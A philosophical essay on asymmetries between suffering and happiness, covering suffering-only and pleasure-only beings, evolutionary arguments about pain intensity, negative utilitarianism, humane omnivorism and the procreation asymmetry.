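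Any justification for creating it must therefore come from benefits to others. Suppose researchers could breed mice that felt pain but no pleasure, and used them to test drugs for anhedonia. The drugs might help patients, but the researchers would still have to explain why that benefit justified giving a mouse a life that contained nothing good for it, and why they could not get the same results another way. On a theory that counts goods other than pleasure, such as achievement, a being without pleasure might still have a life worth living if it had projects. But it would be reckless to create one in the hope that its achievements would make up for its pain.

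In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it, because the result could be suffering on an enormous scale. He does not assume that conscious machines would be incapable of pleasure, but if they were, their makers could not even argue that pleasure made up for the suffering.

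### Two beings in equal pain

People get some comparisons wrong because they use one measure for every decision. Suppose being A's welfare can range from −100 to +100, and being B's only from −100 to 0. If both spend an hour at −40, the hour is equally bad for them, and one dose of painkiller would spare either of them 40 units.

B's total range is half as wide as A's, so weighting by total range would count B's suffering as only 40 × 0.5 = 20. This halves B's claim because B cannot feel pleasure, which has nothing to do with how much B suffers. Chalmers's objection to giving less weight to people with a narrow range of feeling is especially strong here, because B can suffer as much as A.

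The mistake is easy to make when we know only how badly off a being is compared with its own worst state. A and B are both 40% of the way from neutral to their worst. We should multiply that percentage by the negative part of the range, not the total range. The negative part is 100 for both, so the loss is 40 for both. To use the total range, we would first have to express the loss as a share of it, which is 40/200 for A and 40/100 for B. Multiplying these shares by 200 and 100 also gives 40 for each.

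The same point applies to Rethink Priorities' illustration about caged hens. If hens could only suffer but had the same total range, about 6 hens instead of 12 would equal the loss of a year of healthy human life.

The positive part of the range matters for other decisions. The table assumes hedonism and starts with both beings at −40.

| Decision | What to measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose pain to relieve | Suffering prevented in the hour | 40 | 40 |
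| Whose hour to make as good as possible | Distance to the best possible state | 140 | 40 |
| Whether painless death is a loss | Total welfare in the rest of the life | May be above 0 | Never above 0 |
| Whether creating the being benefits it | Total welfare in the whole life | May be above 0 | Never above 0 |

A might still gain more from the painkiller. If A would spend the pain-free hour enjoying a party at +30, the dose would be worth 70 units to A and 40 to B. Someone who wants to produce the most welfare would give it to A. The extra 30 units come from the party, so this choice still counts B's pain as much as A's. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might give the dose to B, whose life contains nothing good.

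### A being that can enjoy but not suffer

Being C is the reverse of B. It can enjoy but cannot suffer, so its welfare ranges from 0 to +100. C counts morally under affective sentientism because pleasure has valence too. Nobody can torture C, but its life can still get worse. If C drops from +60 to 0, it loses 60 units of welfare, as much as B loses in dropping from 0 to −60. These losses matter equally only if suffering does not outweigh an equal amount of happiness.

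Death reverses the comparison between B and C. According to hedonism, a painless death does not harm B but may deprive C of a long and happy future. If both were in danger and neither would suffer in dying, a hedonist should save C. Creating C would also be much easier to defend than creating B, at least for those who think we have some reason to create good lives. C could not complain that its life was bad for it, although its creator might still wrong it by wasting that life or cutting it short.

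Cameron is as close to C as any person in these examples, and her case shows why a being that feels no pain still needs protection. Her right thumb and hip had deteriorated badly without hurting her. A doctor who ignored such damage because it was painless would let her lose the use of her hand. Chappell's argument can also be reversed. If pain would warn C about injuries that threatened its future pleasures, C might be better off with some capacity to suffer, though a painless warning would be better still.

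### What intelligence changes

Intelligence matters most to the question of whether death is a loss. Some beings that can suffer but not enjoy might resemble McMahan's unconnected individuals, which want nothing from their future. Under both hedonism and desire theories, such a being would lose nothing by dying. The woman writing a history of her town does want something from her future, and on some theories that gives her an interest in staying alive. Forming a plan that lasts for years takes some intelligence, though an animal with much less might want to go on living or to reach its young.

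Memory and planning also affect Chappell's argument. The woman could understand an offer of treatment and look forward to her first pleasure, and her memories would connect her to the person who later felt it. An unconnected individual has no such link with its future. If we gave it the capacity for pleasure, good experiences would follow, but it is hard to see how they would benefit the being that had suffered.

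Intelligence could make a suffering-only life worse. The woman might despair on realising that she will never enjoy anything, or dread an operation for weeks. Others have a reason to prevent these further episodes of suffering, but they do not make an hour at −40 any worse. On the unitarian view, her claim to relief is no stronger than that of a suffering-only shrimp in the same amount of pain.

She can also say whether she wants to die. If she asks to live, others have a reason to respect her decision even if hedonism is true and she is mistaken about what is good for her. The shrimp cannot ask for anything, so whoever decides for it can only estimate how much it will suffer and whether it might enjoy anything after all.

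## Does suffering outweigh an equal amount of happiness?

The comparison between a being that can only suffer and one that can only feel happiness depended on 60 units of suffering mattering as much as 60 units of happiness. Many people would deny that they matter equally, for different reasons. Some make the factual claim that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. Some make a claim about value, that suffering counts for more than happiness of the same intensity. Others make a claim about duty, that causing suffering is worse than withholding happiness.

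Each claim could be true without the others. The pain of burning alive may be far more intense than any pleasure, even if a mild pain and an equally mild pleasure cancel out. And someone who thinks equal pains and pleasures cancel out can still object to a doctor who hurts one patient to give another pleasure.

### Are the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures?

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that most people have never had a pleasure so great that they would accept equally long torture in exchange for it. He cites Carl Shulman's evolutionary explanation that an animal can lose all its future offspring in a single moment, but can usually gain at most a chance of one pregnancy or some status that helps it find mates. For example, a doe that would have raised six more fawns loses all six if a wolf kills her, but gains only one from a successful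 mating. If feelings evolved to match what was at stake, a deadly injury should feel much worse than mating feels good.

One objection is that an animal can also gain a great deal, such as power and a huge number of offspring. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* answers that a powerful male still gains his offspring through many separate matings, whereas one accident can prevent all future ones. This seems right for long-lived animals that breed often, but less convincing for an animal that gets one chance to breed and dies soon afterwards, because nearly all its offspring depend on that chance and it has little else to lose.

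The total amount of suffering is a separate question from how bad the worst moments are. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that evolution should produce more suffering than enjoyment, a conclusion he called the Buddhist Premise. In his model, animals that breed feel enjoyment and animals that fail to breed suffer. Feelings use up resources, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. When most animals fail, suffering uses more resources in total because so many animals suffer, so natural selection makes each failure hurt less. Ng thought there would be so many failures that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment.

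Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in that last step. Let n be the number of animals that fail for each one that breeds, E the enjoyment of the one that breeds, and S the suffering of each one that fails. Natural selection reaches equilibrium where n × E′ = S′, meaning that a small increase in resources would add n times as much to a failing animal's suffering as to a successful animal's enjoyment. If the amount of feeling equals the resources used to produce it raised to a power a, between 0 and 1, then E = n^(a/(1−a)) × S. In the table, n = 8 and each failing animal's suffering is 1.

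| Power (a) | Enjoyment of the one that breeds | Total suffering of the eight that fail | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 | Enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 | Suffering |

All three powers satisfy Ng's original assumptions, and nobody knows which, if any, is realistic. The model therefore gives no reason to think that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, or the reverse. In every row, each failing animal also suffers less than the successful one enjoys, the opposite of what Shulman's argument would lead us to expect. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* warns against relying on even the corrected model. It argues that large categories of animal experience don't fit the idea that evolution weakens unavoidable suffering, and that studying the lives of representative animals would tell us more.

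Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project assumed that the worst pain and the best pleasure are equally far from neutral. Fischer distinguishes asymmetries that a theory of welfare implies from those that come from an animal's physiology. He isn't convinced that the best pleasures and worst pains differ in intensity, and because it is so hard to tell, he assumes symmetry by default. Travis Timmerman, who wrote the project's report on asymmetries in theories of welfare, also favours symmetry in such theories unless there is an argument for a specific asymmetry. He adds that evolution could explain why animals try harder to avoid pain than to gain pleasure.

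Giving equal weight to suffering and happiness is a reasonable starting assumption for a calculation. For humans there is some evidence against it, since hardly anyone would accept a minute of burning in exchange for a minute of the greatest joy they remember. But we can infer little about carp from it. The evidence also concerns feelings as they happened to evolve, and Tomasik thinks a mind could in principle have pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

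### Do equal amounts count equally?

It is hard to say what counts as equal amounts of suffering and happiness. Suppose a man puts up with an hour of backache to hear two hours of music and decides that he broke exactly even. The pain may have been twice as intense as the pleasure, with both counting equally, or they may have been equally intense, with pain counting double. We can't tell which from his choice. James Griffin similarly suggested in 1979 that if pain seems to matter more, we could adjust the scale on which we measure pleasure. The claim that suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness therefore makes sense only if intensity is something other than what people will trade, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

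Philosophers who claim that suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness mostly rely on judgements about cases. In *The Moral Asymmetry of Happiness and Suffering*, Mayerfeld (1996) rejects the view that the two count equally, and suggests that insisting on it is one reason many people find utilitarianism hard to take seriously. According to Ajandi, Mayerfeld's later work suggests that suffering matters morally in its own right, apart from how well someone's life is going overall. On this view, a person in agony has a claim to relief even if her life as a whole is much better than most.

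Thomas Hurka argues in a 2010 paper on asymmetries in value that a pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good. G. E. Moore had similarly held that, taken by itself, intense pain is a great evil but intense pleasure is not a great good.

*Suffering and happiness* (Vinding, 2020) compares giving an anaesthetic to a surgery patient with giving a contented person a drug that produces intense joy. The anaesthetic is surely much more important, even if the drug has no drawbacks, but the example doesn't isolate the value of suffering. Few people can imagine a joy as intense as the pain of surgery without an anaesthetic, so they may be comparing unequal amounts. The patient is also worse off than the contented person, and many people would give her priority for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare a mild ache with a clearly stronger pleasure. The Center for Reducing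 Suffering's reply quotes writers who say that suffering still seems more important to them in such cases. Others will disagree, and introspection can't settle the question.

Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, distinguishes two readings of the claim. On the first, pain is worse for the person who feels it than an equal pleasure is good for them. On the second, a loss of welfare matters more morally than an equal gain. If a man's back aches during a concert, the first reading gives him a reason of his own to demand more pleasure in return. On the second, the pleasure could make up for the pain by his own reckoning, and others would still have a reason to wish he had stayed at home. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Tomasik quotes, objects that the second reading replaces people's own scale of how good and bad things are for them with someone else's.

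*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* takes the first reading and tries to explain it. Pain motivates people to pursue certain ends but also distracts them from doing so. A cook who burns her hand badly wants to find the first-aid kit, but the pain makes it harder to remember where she left it. If this is the whole explanation, pain's extra badness comes from its effects, so a pain and a pleasure without such effects could still count equally.

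### Shriver's argument from neuroscience

In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different types of experience with very different effects on welfare. Damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula can leave people saying they feel pain but don't mind it, while damage to the ventral pallidum can take away pleasure. Shriver also cites psychological studies in which bad events had stronger effects than good ones. Positive interactions outnumbered negative ones by about five to one in lasting, happy marriages, and flourishing students had over three positive feelings for each negative one, compared with a little over two for other students.

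Shriver's most original argument is that nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to end, whereas Berridge's work suggests that wanting and liking can occur separately. In one study, former addicts chose solutions with traces of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure from the drug. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar, but would not work to get it. Shriver found no comparable evidence that suffering can occur without a desire to escape it. When researchers damaged a region of monkeys' brains closely connected to the insula, the animals could still identify painful stimuli but no longer tried to avoid them.

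These findings only weakly support a difference in value. Sight and hearing also depend on different parts of the brain, but this does not make a beautiful view worth more than a beautiful song. The ratios count feelings or events without measuring how strong they are. If a quarrel upsets a couple three times as much as a compliment pleases them, they will need three compliments to make up for it, even if distress and delight count equally. At best the ratios support the claim about intensity. One of the ratios Shriver cites is Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada's finding that people need 2.9 positive feelings for each negative one to flourish. In 2013, after critics showed that the mathematics behind this threshold was baseless, the journal published a correction withdrawing the model.

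The argument about desire has a different problem. Shriver counts an experience as suffering only if it is unpleasant and the sufferer wants it to stop. We could define enjoyment as an experience that someone wants to continue, which would connect it just as closely with desire. The brain studies show that some kinds of damage remove both the unpleasantness of pain and the urge to avoid it, but they don't show that the two are inseparable. Even if Shriver is right about the link, it affects value only if experiences matter in proportion to how much someone wants them or wants to be rid of them. A hedonist would reject that, and someone who accepts it should say that a pleasure matters as much as a pain whenever the desire for the pleasure is as strong as the desire to be rid of the pain.

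Shriver concludes that no number of small pleasures from a new cosmetic could justify making an animal suffer to test it, but he allows experiments that prevent more suffering than they cause. His evidence does not establish this appealing rule. He accepts that people sensibly trade pain for pleasure in their own lives, as when someone decides that a party is worth the hangover. If pleasure can make up for pain within one life, a difference in kind between them cannot explain why a customer's pleasure could never make up for an animal's pain. The better explanation concerns our duty to the animal, which gets nothing in return.

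### What a heavier weight would do

A life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is worth 60 − 40 = +20 if the two count equally, 60 − 60 = 0 if suffering counts 1.5 times as much, and 60 − 80 = −20 if it counts double. The table compares this life with two others, using invented figures for each animal's whole life.

| Animal | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Suffering × 1.5 | Suffering × 2 |
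|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 100 | 70 | +30 | −5 | −40 |
| Pig | 60 | 40 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Tortoise | 15 | 5 | +10 | +7.5 | +5 |

If suffering and happiness count equally, the rabbit has the best life and the tortoise the worst. Counting suffering 1.5 times as much as happiness is enough to reverse the order. The weight matters most for species whose lives contain a lot of both, so two people who agree about everything a rabbit feels could disagree about whether its life is worth living. A person who weights suffering heavily may therefore regret that many wild animals exist, even though someone else is glad they do.

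Giving suffering more weight than happiness makes no difference when we compare suffering with suffering. If a pig has 8 units of pain and a tortoise has 4, the pig's pain is twice as bad at any weight, because we multiply both amounts by the same number. But suppose we could either spare the pig its 8 units of pain or give the tortoise 12 units of pleasure. The tortoise's pleasure counts for more if pain and pleasure have equal weight, but the pig's pain counts for more, by 16 to 12, if pain has twice the weight.

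### When happiness cannot make up for suffering

Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, a view philosophers usually trace to Karl Popper. In the weak form, suffering counts some fixed number of times as much as happiness, as in the table. In the absolute form, only suffering counts. In the threshold form, happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for suffering beyond a certain severity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* lists Mayerfeld among the philosophers who consider the most extreme suffering more morally important than anything else.

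R. N. Smart raised the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. If only suffering counts, a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly ought to do it, because nobody would ever suffer again. Negative utilitarians can reply that any real attempt would probably cause immense suffering, and that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem because it would justify painlessly killing everyone to make room for happier beings. The first reply doesn't apply to Smart's imagined case, where the killing is painless, and the second shows only that both theories have a problem. A negative utilitarian could add a rule against killing, but then suffering would no longer be all that matters. The weak form faces a similar objection, because if suffering has a weight of 2, a painless death at birth would benefit the pig in the table.

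Trivial pains are at least as awkward for the absolute form. It implies that a world of perfect bliss would be worse than an empty one if a single inhabitant pricked her finger. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson described a choice between a century of bliss for everyone that ends in one minor pain, and a century of torture. With enough people, the minor pains add up to more than the torture, so the absolute form favours the torture. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* replaces the bliss with a century that feels neither good nor bad. Ordinary utilitarianism then favours the torture too, and only a view that gives extreme suffering strict priority avoids this result. The reply is a good defence of the threshold form, but not of the absolute one.

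Anyone who defends the threshold form has to say where the threshold is. If it lies at an intensity of 80, no amount of happiness can outweigh a moment at 81, but enough happiness can outweigh years at 79. Tomasik suggests that consent could set the threshold. Suffering is past it if the sufferer, in that moment, would give up all future rewards to make it stop. But as his readers pointed out, someone in extreme bliss might also accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, and few people would conclude that such bliss outweighs any amount of suffering. Consent works even worse for animals. A dog at the vet doesn't know what the injection is for, so it would stop a slight pain that its owner would gladly bear. Under this test, no amount of happiness could outweigh that slight pain, only because the dog can't understand what it would gain by bearing it.

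Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that something like a threshold follows from principles that many people find plausible. In outline, and leaving out some structural assumptions, the argument goes like this:

1. Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
2. Adding happy lives makes the world worse, however many there are, if enough slightly bad lives come with them.
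3. By step 1, replacing those slightly bad lives with the terrible ones makes things worse still.
4. So adding the terrible lives makes the world worse however many happy lives come with them.

Someone who simply adds up welfare would reject the first step, because enough slightly bad lives are worse in total than the terrible ones. But she must then say that torture could be the lesser evil if it spared a huge population lives that were only slightly bad. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to accept some form of the threshold, even without knowing where it is.

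### Is it worse to make an animal suffer than to kill it?

Many people think it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms but acceptable to eat animals that farmers have treated well and killed painlessly. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, calls this view humane omnivorism. It allows farmers to take away most of an animal's life. Pigs, for example, can live about 15 years, but farmers usually kill them at about six months.

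McMahan imagines an animal that would provide 20 meals, each giving someone 10 more units of pleasure than a vegetarian meal. We could permissibly cause a person at most a tiny amount of suffering to produce that pleasure. If animal suffering matters a tenth as much, we could cause the animal ten times that amount, which is still small. Yet humane omnivorism permits killing the animal for the same 20 meals. McMahan concludes that the view must assume that a small amount of suffering is worse for the animal than losing many good years.

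A general rule against causing suffering for the sake of benefits would explain this. On a strong version, which McMahan attributes to Seana Shiffrin, we may hurt someone without her consent to spare her greater suffering, but not to give her a pure benefit, however large. McMahan replies that doctors may save an unconscious patient's life with a painful treatment if her remaining life would be good enough to outweigh the pain. Death would not have made her suffer, so the doctors are hurting her for the sake of good experiences. He suspects that we find the rule attractive because we can usually tell which of two pains is worse more easily than we can tell what would benefit a stranger.

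His reply is a good objection to a rule about what we may do to one individual for her own good, but it doesn't show that we may hurt one individual for the good of others, as farmers do to animals. But farmers also kill animals for the good of others, so a restriction on what we may do to one individual for the good of others cannot explain why killing animals would be more acceptable than hurting them.

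Another defence is that an animal's suffering matters but its happiness doesn't. McMahan answers that there would then be a presumption against letting any animal live. Every animal is at risk of suffering, and on this view nothing good in its future could make up for the risk. We could then justify leaving a healthy fox alive only by the benefits to people or the trouble of killing it, which seems false.

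McMahan finds more support for humane omnivorism in his view that death is less bad for animals with weak psychological links to their future. He imagines an animal with a condition that will soon kill it painlessly. Treatment would cause it moderate suffering for a few days, followed by five neutral years and then ten very happy ones. Because the animal has little connection to the happy years, it might be better to let it die. But the same reasoning gives a bad result when the happiness comes first. If treatment would bring a few days of moderate happiness, five neutral years and then weeks of intense suffering, it could be better to save the animal, since it also has little connection to the suffering. To avoid this result, McMahan turns to a widely shared belief about creating lives.

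### Creating lives

Most people think there is a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be full of agony, but no reason to have a child just because it would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to imply that nobody should have children, because almost every child will suffer at some point, and that suffering would count against creating the child while its happiness would count for nothing.

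McMahan avoids this by distinguishing two roles that happiness can play. Happiness may have no "reason-giving weight", meaning that it gives nobody a reason to create a life, but still have "offsetting weight", meaning that it can make up for suffering in the same life. In a life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, 40 units of happiness offset the suffering, and the other 20 give no reason to create the life. Having the child is therefore permissible but not required. If the figures were reversed, the remaining 20 units of suffering would be a reason not to have the child. On a weaker version of the asymmetry, surplus happiness gives some reason to create a life, but a weaker one than the same amount of surplus suffering gives against it.

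The philosopher David Benatar draws a far more pessimistic conclusion, that coming into existence is always a harm, even for a person whose happiness greatly outweighs her suffering. He thinks that pain is bad and pleasure is good. But he also thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. In his view, someone who never exists therefore avoids something bad and loses nothing that matters. His argument does not require pain to be more intense than pleasure, or to count for more when both occur.

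The main reply is that Benatar uses different standards for pain and pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure can't be bad without being bad for anyone. If an absence matters only to someone who exists, the absence of pain isn't good when nobody exists. Benatar defends the difference by pointing out that it explains what most people believe. We are sad to hear of people suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

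McMahan's distinction explains the same reactions without Benatar's conclusion that a century of joy with a single pinprick is worse than never existing. On McMahan's account, happiness gives nobody a reason to populate the empty island, but the happiness in a life there could still make up for its pains. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) notes that some philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for anyone than never existing, which would rule out Benatar's comparison. Others think a good life is better for a person than no life. Nebel finds reasons to be dissatisfied with both positions.

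The procreation asymmetry also solves McMahan's problem about the animal facing weeks of agony. If future suffering is a reason not to create a being, even though it has no present interest in avoiding that suffering, then future suffering can also be a reason not to prolong the life of an animal with little connection to its future. It would therefore be better not to save the animal.

### Where intelligence comes in

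The procreation asymmetry and Benatar's argument apply to shrimps as much as to people, if shrimps can feel. The claim that suffering counts for more than equal happiness doesn't depend on intelligence, since the same weight applies to whoever suffers. The worst pains might vary in intensity with intelligence, but the evolutionary arguments don't show that they do. In one version of Groff and Ng's model, which they offer as an illustration, animals that can sustain more intense feelings have a worse balance of suffering over enjoyment. Even if that is right, animals with more intense feelings aren't necessarily more intelligent.

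Intelligence matters more in comparing suffering with death, because memory and planning are among the links between an animal and its future. But more intelligence doesn't always strengthen the case for treating McMahan's sick animal, which faces a few painful days before its happy years. If the animal has no links with its future, all its later experiences are equally remote from it, so its happiness can fully offset its suffering, as in a life that hasn't begun. We may then either treat it or let it die. An animal with weak links is closely connected to the painful days but hardly at all to the happy years, so it may be better to let it die. A person has strong links to both, so we should treat her. McMahan admits that the result for the animal with weak links seems implausible, though not highly so.

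Most farmed animals probably belong in that middle group. McMahan suspects that pigs have stronger links to their future than cows, and cows stronger links than chickens, but that all have some. Even if we discount the later years heavily, the pleasure a pig would get from eating for another month could outweigh the difference in pleasure between a pork dinner and a vegetarian one.
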